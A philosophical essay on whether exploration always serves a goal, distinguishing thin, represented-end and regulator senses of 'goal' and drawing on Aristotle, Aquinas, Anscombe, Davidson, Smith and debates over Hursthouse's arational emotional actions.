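# Does Every Action Serve a Goal? Exploration and the Idea of Goal-Free Behaviour

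## The objection and its premises

Exploration is trying unfamiliar things, which may reveal new facts, options or goals. Exploitation is using existing knowledge to get what one already wants. Biologists, psychologists, economists and computer scientists study how organisms, people, firms and machines divide their effort between the two, since effort put into one is usually unavailable for the other. March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) lists search, experimentation, play and discovery under exploration, and refinement, production, efficiency and execution under exploitation. For example, a foraging animal can keep feeding at a berry bush it knows or leave to look for other bushes.

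People, including scientists, often describe this distinction as one between exploring and pursuing a goal. In *Mode switching in organisms for solving explore-versus-exploit problems*, a study of an electric fish, Biswas, Lamperski and colleagues (2023) describe exploring as making costly movements to gather information, and exploiting as using earlier information "to achieve a goal". That description mentions a goal only for exploiting. Yet Biswas and colleagues also call exploratory behaviour in organisms "purposeful", and it is hard to see how behaviour could be purposeful without having a goal in some sense of the word.

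*Exploration versus exploitation in space, mind, and society*, a wide-ranging review of search by Hills, Todd and colleagues (2015), is similarly inconsistent in its use of "goal". It defines search as "seeking a goal under uncertainty", which gives every search a goal. It also says that a mind holds its goals stable to exploit and relaxes them to explore, and a passage on deliberation contrasts "the search (exploration)" with "the action (exploitation)". These statements need not conflict, because the goal a searcher seeks may be food or a lost key, while the goal she relaxes may be her hold on her current task. But on that reading, "goal" means different things in different statements.

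The standard objection to the contrast is that whatever anyone does on purpose serves some goal, so exploring is one more way of pursuing goals. It concerns actions. An action is something an agent does intentionally, as opposed to a movement that merely happens to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates the difference with an arm that goes up because its owner raises it and an arm that goes up because someone tickles a sleeper. As an argument, the objection runs like this:

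1. Whatever an agent does intentionally, she does for some goal.
2. To act for a goal is to work toward it.
3. People explore intentionally.
4. So exploring is working toward a goal, and nobody can sensibly contrast the two.

The third premise needs a small restriction. Hills and colleagues count it as exploration when someone scanning a display for an F selects the next letter to check, and people select about 20 to 40 letters a second. Presumably nobody selects each letter intentionally. So the objection applies only to exploration that people do on purpose, which still includes most of what the word suggests outside a laboratory. The objection depends mainly on the other two premises, and both contain the word "goal".

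One example is enough to test these premises. A woman has a free afternoon in a town she has never visited. She leaves her hotel with no destination, map or list of sights, turns into whichever street looks interesting, and goes back when she has had enough. Another guest leaves to see the cathedral before it closes. Everyone would say that the woman is exploring and that the other guest is not, or is exploring much less. Is the woman pursuing a goal?

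### Three senses of "goal"

A goal in the thinnest sense, or "goal as description", is any description under which the agent wanted to do what she did. This idea depends on the view, widely accepted among philosophers, that one piece of behaviour fits many descriptions and that the agent need not have acted intentionally under all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Donald Davidson's example of a man who flips a switch, turns on a light and, by the same movement, alerts a burglar. He flipped the switch and turned on the light intentionally, but he did not intentionally alert the burglar, whose presence played no part in his thinking. So "turning on the light" is a goal in this sense, unlike "alerting the burglar".

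Wanting can also be understood in a thin sense. *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions* separates a strong sense of wanting, which goes with pleasure and preference, from a weak sense in which a person can want something she finds unappealing or even repugnant. Most people want to go to the dentist only in the weak sense. Philosophers use a still broader term, "pro attitudes", for all states in which someone is in favour of something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire lists among them a craving for gin, a preference for mangoes over peaches, having world conquest as one's goal, and an inclination to provoke for its own sake. Having a goal in the ordinary sense is one pro attitude among many, but in the thin sense of "goal", having any pro attitude counts as having a goal.

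The walker has a goal of this kind. She wanted to wander about or look round the town, and she is doing so. If a friend asks why she went out, she might answer, "No particular reason." Anscombe holds in *Intention* (1957) that the question "Why?" still applies when someone gives this answer, though it would not if she said, "I didn't know I was doing that." For Anscombe, intentional actions are the ones to which this question applies, so the walk is still an action, and the walker meant to do it under some description. On this reading the first premise is nearly a truism, and an opponent loses little by granting it.

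The second premise is implausible on the same reading. Working toward a goal means acting to get closer to an end that one has not yet reached. If the walker's goal is to wander about, she is already doing so from the moment she leaves the hotel, and her later steps bring her no closer to it because they are part of the wandering itself. Sometimes an agent has yet to reach a thin goal (the other guest wants to see the cathedral and hasn't seen it yet), but the definition doesn't require this.

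People who contrast exploring with pursuing a goal more often seem to have a more demanding notion in mind. A goal as represented end is a state of affairs that the agent has in mind beforehand and that would count as success if it came about. The other guest has such a goal. He can say before he sets out what would count as success, and halfway there he can say how far he has to go. If he arrives to find the doors locked, he has failed, even if the walk was pleasant. The second premise sounds right for ends like his, because acting for such an end is the same as trying to bring it about, and there is something left to do until it comes about.

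The example puts the first premise in doubt, because the walker acts intentionally without a represented end. Many real walkers do have such an end, such as knowing the town better by evening. But attributing one to her would be a conjecture about what was in her mind, and it does not follow from her having gone for a walk on purpose. Calling the walk "purposive" would not settle the matter either, because Butterfill, in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues that agents perform one kind of purposive action without any awareness of reasons for it.

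A goal as regulator is a target that steers behaviour because the agent or mechanism corrects departures from it. No one needs to have the target in mind. Hills and colleagues describe a rule from foraging theory under which an animal does best to leave a patch of food once its intake rate there falls to the average for the whole environment. Animals' observed behaviour broadly fits the rule, and a bumblebee can conform to it without any idea of an average. Targets can also control exploration. In the theories of limited rationality that March surveys, a firm searches for new options when its best known option falls below its target, and searches less when that option is somewhat above the target.

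The walker uses many regulators of this sort during her afternoon. She keeps her balance, stays out of the traffic, and perhaps turns back when a street begins to look like the last one. Every action may well involve a regulator, since several philosophers think that guidance, the monitoring and correction of an activity while it unfolds, is part of what makes a movement an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Kieran Setiya's version, on which the agent's desire not only causes the behaviour but "continues to guide behaviour towards its object". So the first premise has a good chance of being true in this sense, although for a less trivial reason than before. The second premise is true of some regulators and false of others. If the walker steers by a church tower, she gets nearer to it, but keeping her balance only maintains a condition she has been in all along and brings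 her no nearer to anything.

The objection is therefore weaker than it sounds. Its conclusion follows only if "goal" has the same sense in both premises, but a listener accepts the first by thinking of the thin sense, in which it could hardly be false, and the second by thinking of destinations and finished products.

An objector can try to supply that single sense by rewriting the thin goal as a state of affairs. "She wanted to wander" becomes "she wanted it to be the case that she had wandered". This is not yet the case when she leaves the hotel, so she can work toward it. Some philosophers have analysed action in general this way, as bringing it about that something is so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others such as Michael Thompson object that the formula may distort the practical thought it is meant to capture.

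Even if the formula is harmless, it doesn't obviously rescue the argument. If the walker's end is to have wandered, she reaches it within a minute or two, and the next three hours need some other explanation. If her end is to have wandered until six o'clock, then she fails if she goes back at half past four because her feet hurt, though she wouldn't see it that way. "To have wandered for as long as she felt like it" avoids both problems. But a represented end has to be something she had in mind, as a standard of success, before she set out, and the grammar of the rewritten sentence is not evidence that she did.

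### Three conclusions

People draw at least three conclusions from the objection, often without separating them: that exploration has some goal, that it serves a goal the agent already had, and, most boldly, that the contrast between exploration and goal pursuit is empty. The argument makes a good case for the first, provided that "goal" has its thin sense. The other two are different claims, not stronger wordings of the first.

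Even if exploration has some goal, the agent may not have had that goal beforehand, and it may be nothing more than to explore. The walker may have formed the wish to look around only at the hotel door, in service of nothing else she cared about. Or she may pass a bookbinder's workshop, go in, and come out wanting to learn the craft. That goal can't explain why she turned into the street, because she didn't have it yet. In both cases, she could still have had a goal at every moment of the afternoon. To show that her exploring served an earlier goal, someone would have to identify the goal and give evidence that the exploring depended on it, for instance that she would have stayed in without it.

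The inference that the contrast is empty fails for a different reason. Sprinting is a way of running, so contrasting it with running would be odd, but coaches often contrast it with distance running. Similarly, if exploring is one way of pursuing goals, the phrase "exploring versus pursuing a goal" is careless, but there may still be a real difference between exploring and other ways of pursuing them. Even if the two hotel guests both have goals, they differ in what they can say beforehand, what would count as failure and how a closed road would affect their plans.

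The scientific distinction between exploration and exploitation is safer still, because its definitions often don't depend on the absence of a goal. *Balancing Collective Exploration and Exploitation in Multi-Agent and Multi-Robot Systems*, a review, reports that no single definition covers all the fields that use the two terms, and gives three features by which observers tell them apart: patterns of behaviour, the uncertainty of the choices, and their expected outcomes. March emphasises that the returns from exploration are less certain and more remote in time. *The role of exploration and exploitation in primate communication* likewise contrasts trying new options, which may lead to better outcomes later, with taking the best known option for its immediate return. An animal can do both to get food, so the contrast stays informative even where exploration serves a goal the agent already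 had. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* derives several kinds of information-seeking from the single objective of minimising surprise, and still treats successful behaviour as a balance between gaining reward and gaining information.

Philosophers in the wider debate accept different parts of the argument. A long tradition that includes Aristotle and Davidson holds that every action has a goal, though Davidson requires a goal only in the thin sense. Other philosophers maintain that people do some things intentionally but for no purpose. One could also argue that every action has an aim but that the agent need not be working toward it, because activities such as strolling have no end point.

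Some of those who agree that exploration has a goal treat exploration as a means to something the agent already wants. Others treat information as a goal in its own right, as Peterson (2021) does in modelling an animal that chooses its actions to maximise the value of what it learns. Gozli and Dolcini (2018), in *Reaching Into the Unknown*, deny that exploring is acting without a goal and regard it as a way of finding new goals. Sceptics suspect that an ingenious theorist could describe any behaviour as the pursuit of some goal, which would make the objection true but uninformative. Answering them requires an account of what behaviour without a goal would be like.

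## The case that every action has a goal

The claim that people always act for some goal goes back at least to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, from about 350 BC. The book opens with the remark that people think every art, inquiry, action and pursuit aims at some good. Aristotle gives examples but no proof: medicine aims at health, shipbuilding at a vessel, and strategy at victory. He adds that goals form chains, since bridle-makers work for the sake of riding, and soldiers ride for the sake of victory. He also distinguishes goals that are products separate from the activity from goals that are the activities themselves, but the difference does not matter for his purposes.

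By that standard, the woman wandering through an unfamiliar town has an end, provided she wanted to wander. So the opening claim supports the idea that every action has a goal only in the weakest sense, goal as description. Aristotle's examples, a ship and a victory, suggest more than this because they are represented ends. They may well lead a reader to accept a stronger claim than the one Aristotle makes.

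### Aquinas on the will

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, does offer a proof. It comes in *Man’s Ultimate End*, the opening question of the part of his *Summa Theologiae* that deals with human conduct, and it goes roughly like this:

1. The only properly human actions are those of which a person is the master.
2. People are masters of what they do through reason and will, so properly human actions come from a deliberate act of willing.
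3. Whatever comes from a power, such as sight or the will, takes its character from the object of that power.
4. The object of the will is the end and the good.
5. So every properly human action is for the sake of an end.

The fourth step matters most. Aquinas says that the end is the object of willing as colour is the object of seeing, so nobody can will without willing something, just as nobody can see without seeing something. This is hard to deny, but the thing willed may be just the action itself. Aquinas accepts this. He answers the objection that some actions are ultimate ends, and therefore not for the sake of anything, by saying that the agent's act of willing is still for the sake of the action.

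He asks for slightly more than Aristotle does. He says that someone who acts on her own initiative knows her end, and that reason settles it in advance. The walker's decision to wander would meet this requirement, because she knew what she was setting out to do, even though no particular result would have counted as success.

Aquinas also has a broader argument that covers animals and inanimate things. He argues that an agent not fixed on some effect would not do one thing rather than another, so everything that acts must tend toward an end. In *Summa Contra Gentiles, Book III*, he adds that the agent need not know the end, because the target is the arrow's end as well as the archer's. This is close to the idea of a goal as regulator, which also requires no awareness, but it requires even less, since an arrow does not correct its flight.

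The broader argument is less convincing than the one about the will. Suppose the walker turns left because she is on the left-hand pavement when she reaches the corner. Her position explains why she went left rather than right, but it was not her goal. Aquinas could reply that any cause with a definite effect tends toward that effect as its end. But then falling stones have ends too, so having an end does not distinguish people who act on purpose.

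### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes three things a person can ask for with "Why?". These are evidence ("Why do you think they're serving chips?" "The sign said so"), a cause ("Why did the lights go out?" "We blew a fuse") and someone's reason ("Why did he leave the lecture?" "He needed more coffee"). Anscombe uses the third question to mark out intentional actions. It doesn't apply to the jerk of someone's body as she falls asleep, even though she may be aware of it.

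This could be the start of an argument for the first premise. If an action is intentional, we can ask for the agent's reason, and we will learn her goal from the answer. But the argument has two gaps.

One possibility is that the agent, like the walker, has no particular reason for acting. In *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, Singh quotes Anscombe's comparison with asking how much money is in someone's pocket, where "None" is a good answer. Singh concludes that, for Anscombe, someone can act intentionally without acting for a reason, though he notes that some of Michael Thompson's remarks suggest a different reading of her.

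The other gap is between reasons and goals. Anscombe recognises general motives, such as friendship, and backward-looking motives, such as revenge. A man who kills his brother's killer in revenge has a goal, since he wants the killer dead, but the reason he gives is something that has already happened, not a further goal that the death will serve.

So Anscombe's account guarantees only a goal as description. An action is often intentional under several descriptions, which form a series. In her main example, a man moves his arm up and down, and by doing so he works a pump, refills a house's water supply and poisons the people who live there. Each description gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes. The walker's series is shorter. She puts one foot in front of the other, and by doing so she walks and wanders about the town, and the series may end there.

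Anscombe does limit how often a series of reasons can stop early. "For no particular reason" doesn't always make sense as an answer. If a man spent a week carrying his furniture into the garden and said this, his neighbours would not understand him. And if nobody ever gave any other answer, she argues, the question "Why?" would not exist, and neither would intentional action. Her argument implies that people must often act for further ends, but it allows that they sometimes may not.

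She also holds that anyone who wants something can say what is desirable about it. *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions* explains that, on her view, a claim to want something is unintelligible if the person sees nothing good in it. "Good" here includes what is pleasant, useful, beautiful and much else. Critics object that people sometimes want a thing because it is bad. The reply is to ask what good they see in its badness, which might be the thrill or the chance to defy authority.

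Even if this view is right, the walker can satisfy it by saying that wandering is restful or that the streets are pretty. She is saying what she likes about the activity, and she need not expect to get anything from it later. Anscombe distinguishes practical reasoning by the fact that the agent wants something some way beyond what she is doing now. Working toward a goal requires this distance, but wanting alone doesn't.

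### Davidson's primary reasons

Davidson agrees with much of this but thinks that reasons are causes. On his account, every action has a "primary reason" consisting of two mental states. Finlay's *Motivation to the Means* quotes his definition, in which the two states are a pro attitude toward actions with a certain property and a belief that this action, under the description in question, has that property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there.

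This leads almost directly to the first premise, that every action has an end. Whatever someone does intentionally, she does for a primary reason, and the pro attitude in that reason identifies an end.

Davidson insists on causes because people often have reasons that they don't act on. Suppose Larry also likes cream soda and knows that Gus sells it. Either pair of states would make sense of his visit, but Davidson says that the pair that explains it is the one that caused it. Anscombe denies that reasons are causes, and her followers and Davidson's still disagree about how reasons explain actions. But both sides can accept that Larry went for a haircut.

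Davidson's man at the light switch wants to turn on the light, and turning on the light is also one description of what he is doing. Finlay concludes that the end and the means are identical here. He contrasts this with wanting a state of affairs, such as the Chicago Cubs winning the World Series, which may involve no action by the person who wants it. Davidson's definition mentions only pro attitudes toward actions, so the goal it gives every action can be the action itself under some description. The definition leaves open whether the agent also has some result in mind.

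### Smith's argument from direction of fit

Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) ties motivation to goals more directly. His argument relies on a difference between beliefs and desires that philosophers call direction of fit. They often explain it with an example of Anscombe's, in which a man goes shopping with a list and a detective follows him, writing down everything he buys. If the purchases don't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in what he bought, but if they don't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they are supposed to fit the world, while desires are like the shopper's because the world is supposed to fit them.

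Smith then argues as follows:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world is supposed to fit.
3. To be in a state that the world is supposed to fit is to desire something.
4. So anyone who has a motivating reason desires something.

He aims to show that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone. He starts from the link between motivation and goals, which he treats as part of what "motivating reason" means. Someone who doubts that every action has a goal will want a reason to accept that link.

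Smith's explanation of the metaphor is more useful here. He proposes that when a person perceives that something is not the case, a belief that it is the case tends to disappear, while a desire for it tends to persist and disposes her to bring it about. Such a desire is very close to a goal as regulator. The walker plausibly has a desire to wander. If a talkative shopkeeper detains her, she makes an excuse and leaves, and if the street leads back to her hotel, she turns round. But as long as she is wandering, the world already fits her desire, and she only has to carry on. So even on Smith's account, someone can have a goal without having anything left to achieve.

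Two objections to this kind of theory matter less than they seem to. Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard doubt that a desire for an end can by itself explain why someone takes the means. Nagel asks, as Finlay reports, how thirst could get anyone to put a coin in a slot, and his answer involves a capacity to respond to reasons. Finlay objects that Smith identifies motivating reasons with mental states, when a person's reason is normally a consideration she takes to favour the action. Either criticism may be correct, but the action would still have a goal, because the person puts the coin in the slot to get a drink.

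A more relevant limitation is that Smith's argument covers only people who have a motivating reason. According to *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions*, someone who does something simply because she feels like it doesn't do it for a reason, although there is a reason why she did it. If so, his argument leaves out the cases most likely to be exceptions.

### From some end to one end

People who accept that every action has some end sometimes go on to claim that there is one end, such as happiness or survival, that all actions serve. If that were true, exploring would serve it too. But it doesn't follow. Let S(x, y) mean that action x serves end y. The two claims are then:

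- Every action serves some end: ∀x ∃y S(x, y)
- There is some end that every action serves: ∃y ∀x S(x, y)

Logicians call the step from "every action has a goal" to "there is one goal that every action has" a quantifier shift. Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, illustrates the mistake with fathers: every father has a child, but there is no child that all fathers have. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* repeats another common comparison, that all roads end somewhere but not all in the same place.

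Anscombe and Peter Geach, among others, accuse Aristotle of this mistake. His first sentence does go from "some good" to "the good" at which all things aim. Green defends the sentence by taking "the good" to mean goodness in general, which is related to particular goods as colour is to red. On that reading, the sentence means only that everything people aim at is a good of some kind.

The second chapter is harder to defend. There Aristotle says that if people desire some end for itself and everything else for its sake, and if they don't choose everything for the sake of something else, this end must be the chief good. Critics think he uses the second condition to prove the first. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, argues that they are separate conditions that together imply the conclusion. Call an end universal if people pursue every end for its sake, and non-instrumental if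 they pursue it for the sake of no other end. Suppose there is at least one of each. People pursue every end, including the non-instrumental one, for the sake of the universal end. But they pursue the non-instrumental end for the sake of no other end, so the two must be the same. By the same reasoning, there can't be a second end of either kind.

This argument is valid, but it assumes that there is a universal end, which someone who doubts that all actions serve one goal will dispute. Vranas also finds a smaller gap in Aristotle's support for the other condition. Aristotle says that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would go on forever. But it could instead go in a circle, as when someone works to earn, earns to eat and eats to work.

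Scholars still disagree about how to read the passage. *Revisiting the Boy-and-Girl Fallacy at Nicomachean Ethics I 2* (2021) relies on a particular manuscript to argue that Aristotle did not commit the fallacy. Whether he did matters little here, because no one in this debate defends the inference. If anything, the thought behind his second condition supports the walker's case. People can't want everything for the sake of something else, so they must want some things for their own sake, and wandering about could be one of them.

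Aquinas gives separate arguments for a single ultimate end, and in *Man’s Ultimate End* he considers play as a possible exception. He concedes that play serves no end outside itself, but says it is pleasant or restful and so contributes to the good of the player, whose complete good is his ultimate end. He could say the same of an afternoon's wandering. But he also says that although all people want their own fulfilment, they disagree about what it consists in, some choosing riches and others pleasure. We therefore say very little about what the walker is doing if we say only that she is seeking her fulfilment.

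### Absent-minded movements

Aquinas considers the objection that people do many things without deliberating, such as moving a hand or foot, or stroking their beard while thinking hard about something else. He replies that these are not properly human actions, because they don't come from the deliberation of reason, and that they have at most "a sort of imagined end".

This reply makes the thesis partly a matter of definition. Beard-stroking looked like something people do without an end, and Aquinas excludes it from the actions he is discussing. The exclusion is fair because he bases it on the lack of deliberation, not the lack of an end. He requires deliberation because people are masters only of what they do through reason and will, and that reason makes no reference to ends. The definition alone would still allow an exception, something a person deliberately wills without an end, but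 his fourth step rules this out by saying that whatever a person wills is an end.

Modern philosophers face the same choice over doodling during a phone call. *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions* treats the choice as largely a matter of definition. If acting intentionally means acting knowingly and voluntarily, then people usually doodle intentionally, and whether they have any goal is a real question. If it means acting for a reason, then doodling is voluntary but not intentional, so it can't be a counterexample. Not everyone would accept the narrower definition as an account of ideal action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reading of the Daoist classic *Daode Jing* in which the ideal way of acting is neither unconscious nor purposeful.

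The narrower definition also makes the thesis harder to apply to exploring. The walker may have deliberated about going out, but she probably didn't deliberate at most of the corners. Aquinas replies that a traveller need not think about his destination at every step, because his original intention remains in force. This works for the traveller because his destination explains why he took one road rather than another. But the walker's intention to wander explains only why she kept walking, not why she chose one street over another. So either each turn has the thin goal of wandering, or it is like beard-stroking and isn't an action at all. Either way, the thesis doesn't supply a goal that explains where she went.

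### "Because she wanted to"

Davidson's schema is just as easy to satisfy. Suppose the only explanation for the walk is that she wanted to take it. Then she had a pro attitude toward wandering round the town, and she believed that was what she was doing. These are the two parts of a primary reason, and the only end involved is the wandering itself. Davidson says in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that people who claim to have acted for no reason mean that they had no reason beyond wanting to do what they did.

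In conversation, people often mean something else by "because I wanted to", and *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions* lists several uses. Someone who gives this answer when asked why she sold her car is probably telling the questioner to mind his own business. A man who says he returned stolen property because he wanted to may mean that nobody forced him, that he just felt an impulse to do it, or that he had no ulterior motive, such as staying out of jail. None of these answers names a result the speaker was trying to achieve, and the last denies that he had a certain kind of further goal.

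An old argument for psychological egoism, the view that people only ever act selfishly, also starts from the fact that people do what they want. Suppose a woman sits up all night with a sick neighbour. According to this argument, she was being selfish because she was satisfying her own desire. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, answered the argument in sermons that he published in 1726. Any desire that moves someone to act is her own, whatever it is a desire for, and the woman's desire was for her neighbour to be comfortable. If acting on one's own desire were enough to make an act selfish, every creature would always act selfishly, and calling someone selfish would no longer distinguish her from anybody else.

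The argument that every action has a goal can go wrong in the same way. "She wanted to" shows that the walker had a goal in the thin sense, just as it would show that the neighbour's visitor was "selfish" in a sense that covers everything anyone does on purpose. The listener makes a mistake by going back to the ordinary meanings of these words and concluding that the visitor was looking after herself, or that the walker was trying to get somewhere.

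But the parallel is not complete. The thin sense of "goal" is much closer to ordinary usage than the thin sense of "selfish". If someone asks the walker what she was aiming to do, "just wander round" is a normal answer, whereas hardly anyone would call the visitor selfish on learning that she wanted to help. The stronger version of the claim about goals is also more plausible, since people who act on purpose do have some result in mind in most of what they do, from buying bread to catching trains. The stronger claim that people seek only their own benefit looks false in the case of the sick neighbour, where an egoist has to suppose that the visitor had a hidden motive. The comparison with egoism shows that wanting to do something is no evidence of having a result in mind, but it doesn't show that anyone has ever acted without one. Showing that requires examples, and the best known are Rosalind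 Hursthouse's cases of people who act out of strong emotion.

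## Actions said to be done for no purpose

In *Arational Actions* (1991), Hursthouse describes people who kick doors in anger, jump up and down for joy, or gouge holes in a photograph of someone they hate. One throws an "uncooperative" tin opener out of the window, and a widower rolls around in his dead wife's clothes. Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, list the three features that she thinks most such actions share, and that make them "arational":

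- The agent acts intentionally.
- She does not act for a reason.
- She would not have done it if she had not been in the grip of an emotion.

Hursthouse's version of the second condition, quoted by Wiegman (2020) in *Emotional Actions Without Goals*, is that no true statement of the form "X did it in order to..." or "X was trying to..." would "reveal the favorable light in which the agent saw what he did". Running away from a bull doesn't meet this condition, because the runner wants to stay alive and believes that running will help. Hursthouse also allows exceptions among her own cases. A parent might rumple a child's hair in order to show affection, which is an ordinary reason.

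To argue that not every intentional action comes from a desire and a suitable belief, Hursthouse rules out the pairs that might explain what the woman does with the photograph. The woman might want to express her hatred and believe that this is a way to do it, or she might expect to enjoy it. Hursthouse denies that the woman needs to have either thought, and Scarantino and Nielsen agree that people often do such things without any separate wish for expression or pleasure. The woman might instead want to hurt her rival and believe that she is doing so. But according to Bloom's *Explaining Emotional Outbursts* (2010), Hursthouse thinks that a fitting belief would have to be "something absurd", such as that the photograph is the rival.

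Hursthouse denies that the woman had the belief but accepts that she had a desire, which was simply to gouge holes in the picture. The woman therefore has a goal as description, and the first premise survives in its thin sense. But the cases do threaten the claim that everyone who acts intentionally has a represented end. Wiegman makes this explicit by taking a goal to be an outcome that the agent wants to bring about. He points out that if the woman had selected her behaviour for the sake of an outcome, some "in order to" statement would be true of her. Someone who jams a finger in a door and then punches it is probably not trying to bring about a state of affairs in which the door has been punched.

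### Finding a reason for the outburst

Michael Smith replied in 1998 that Hursthouse had overlooked the simplest pair of desire and belief. The widower wanted to roll around in his wife's clothes, and he believed he could do so just by doing what he was doing. The door and the photograph can be explained in the same way. Smith admits that the explanation is "distinctly unsatisfying" because it leaves unclear where such a strange desire comes from. He therefore adds that the man is grieving, and that grief disposes people to cry, dwell on memories and hold on to things that remind them of the dead. But he still thinks the desire and the belief make the rolling an action rather than something that merely happens to the man.

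This reply gives the widower a goal only in the thin sense, as "because she wanted to" did for the walker. Hursthouse's cases did not rule out goals in that sense.

Peter Goldie tried to give a fuller explanation in 2000. He thinks hatred easily explains why Jane would want to scratch out Joan's eyes, but not why she would want to scratch them out of a photograph. Jane would never attack Joan, so she only wishes to, which for Goldie means that she desires it and imagines the desire satisfied. Scratching the photograph expresses the wish. Scarantino and Nielsen object that Jane could imagine the attack and do nothing, so the wish alone doesn't explain why she scratches the photograph. It also doesn't explain actions on objects that symbolize nothing, such as kicking a table in anger. Goldie concedes that Hursthouse's explanation is more likely to be right in those cases.

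Bennett (2021), in *The Problem of Expressive Action*, argues that people can act out of emotion for a reason without aiming at any further end. His main example is Achilles, who drags Hector's body round the walls of Troy in grief for Patroclus. Readers can see why Achilles might have thought this was the thing to do, and Bennett thinks they couldn't if emotion had simply overpowered him. On his view, an expressive action is its own end, and the agent chooses it because it does justice to the situation. Achilles would then have had a reason for his action, even though he wasn't working toward anything. The account is less convincing for the man who kicks a door because its lock is jammed, since he may regret the kick at once and it is hard to believe he thought it did justice to the situation.

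Bloom, by contrast, denies that the troublesome cases are intentional. He says that someone who has identified her emotion acts to express it, so Davidson's account applies. If she hasn't identified it, her outburst is more like a reflex, although we can still blame her for failing to learn to control her temper. But a man can know he is angry and kick the door with no thought of expressing anything. Bloom classes at least some actions like this as compulsive, and therefore unintentional. Yet the man can aim his kick, and he might well hold back if a child were behind the door, so it seems better to accept that he kicked it on purpose.

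### Explaining the action by the emotion

Other philosophers accept Hursthouse's conclusion and try to explain how an emotion can move someone without a belief and a desire. Sabine Döring argued in 2003 that emotions represent things as being a certain way, which only sometimes provides an end. Fear represents something as dangerous, which gives the frightened person the end of avoiding it. Grief represents a death as a loss, but it provides no end because the mourner can't undo the loss. In such cases, Döring says, the person is moved by the emotion's affect, meaning the way it feels.

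If Döring is right, the widower acts without a represented end, and an emotional feeling moves him instead. But Scarantino and Nielsen point out that many feelings, such as that of air from a ceiling fan blowing through one's hair, don't move anyone to act. Döring doesn't explain why emotional feelings are different. Wiegman adds that if the feeling is pleasant, the agent's goal may just be to prolong it.

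Scarantino and Nielsen argue more directly that belief-desire pairs are neither sufficient nor necessary for emotional action. To show that the pairs aren't sufficient, they imagine a second widower who has a fetish for his dead wife's clothes and rolls around in them without grief or any other emotion. He has the same belief and desire as the first widower, so the pair alone can't be what makes the first man's action emotional.

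To show that the pairs aren't necessary, they use Craig DeLancey's example of a man who, enraged at a dog that attacked his daughter, keeps shooting it long after it is dead. If he were acting on a desire to kill the dog and a belief that shooting would kill it, he would stop when he saw it was dead. Similarly, a man who believes snow may bring down his roof and wants his family to be safe should collect the coats and find the best exit, but a man gripped by fear forgets the coats and shouts contradictory instructions.

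The first argument seems right, but Smith can accept most of it. He uses the pair to explain why the rolling is an action, and mentions grief to explain where the desire came from. The second argument works against a desire to kill the dog. It works less well against Smith's minimal version, on which the man wants to shoot the dog and knows that he is doing so, because that desire could easily continue after the dog is dead. Smith can avoid the counterexample this way, but only by attributing to the man a goal that adds nothing to a description of what he is doing.

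Scarantino and Nielsen's own theory is that an emotion is a tendency toward a certain kind of result, which takes priority over whatever else the person is doing. Anger tends toward removing an obstacle that someone is to blame for, shame toward hiding a flawed self, and love toward being close to someone. The person can still exercise some control over whether and how she pursues the result. They then divide up Hursthouse's cases:

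- Some actions serve the emotion's goal. Rumpling a lover's hair is a way of being close to him.
- In others, the person can't or won't pursue that goal and turns to a symbol of it. The widower can't be close to his wife, so he makes do with her clothes.
- In a few, the action has no connection with the goal. A man whose boss has insulted him over the phone kicks the door because the boss isn't there.

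They compare the last kind to the behaviour of a male stickleback that can't mate because the female isn't responding, and instead makes the movements it normally uses to ventilate a nest.

Although this theory rejects belief-desire explanations, it gives most of Hursthouse's examples a goal. Scarantino and Nielsen dislike the word "arational" because it suggests that people do these things for no reason. So an opponent of the first premise who relies on their arguments against Smith has little more than the kicked door as an example of action without a goal.

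Wiegman thinks that more of these actions have no goal, because he defines a goal more strictly. For him, a goal is a single representation that determines both which behaviour the agent selects and what would count as satisfying it. A thermostat's set temperature is a simple model, since it helps determine both when the heating comes on and when it goes off. Wiegman proposes that emotions can select a behaviour without setting a condition for satisfying it, so that an angry person selects an attack although she represents nothing that determines what the attack is supposed to achieve. He still counts the attack as an action, because she organises it. On this view, the man with the gun lacks even a goal as regulator, at least as far as the dog's death is concerned, which would explain why he doesn't stop.

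Part of Wiegman's evidence is an experiment on triggered displaced aggression. Researchers annoyed half the participants with hard anagrams, jarring music and a frustrated voice telling them to speak up, while the other half had an easier time. An assistant, a different person from the one who had annoyed them, then either misread some prompts and politely reported a below-average score, or made no mistakes and reported an average one. The participants then evaluated the assistant, believing this would affect the assistant's chances of a summer internship. Only those who had been annoyed and then had the assistant who made mistakes and reported a low score gave a negative evaluation.

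Wiegman argues that the annoyed participants can't have wanted to censure the assistant for the mistakes or the bad news, since participants who had both but had not been annoyed earlier showed no such desire. This doesn't follow, because being annoyed may make someone want to punish a slight he would otherwise ignore, and he would then have that goal whatever caused it. Wiegman also considers whether the participants were trying to restore their status after being made to feel small. He replies that this wouldn't explain why people who had been annoyed but got no bad news were not aggressive. This argument is better, though he says his examples are not meant to be conclusive.

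If at least one of these cases succeeds, and the man who kicks the door has no goal except in the thinnest sense, then the first premise is false in the more demanding senses. But kicking a door is not much like exploring. Scarantino and Nielsen say that people acting out of emotion typically feel an urge to act quickly and use only part of the information available to them. Someone exploring a town, however, is in no hurry and takes in more than she needs. The objector could restrict the premise to people who are not acting out of emotion, and it would still apply to the walker.

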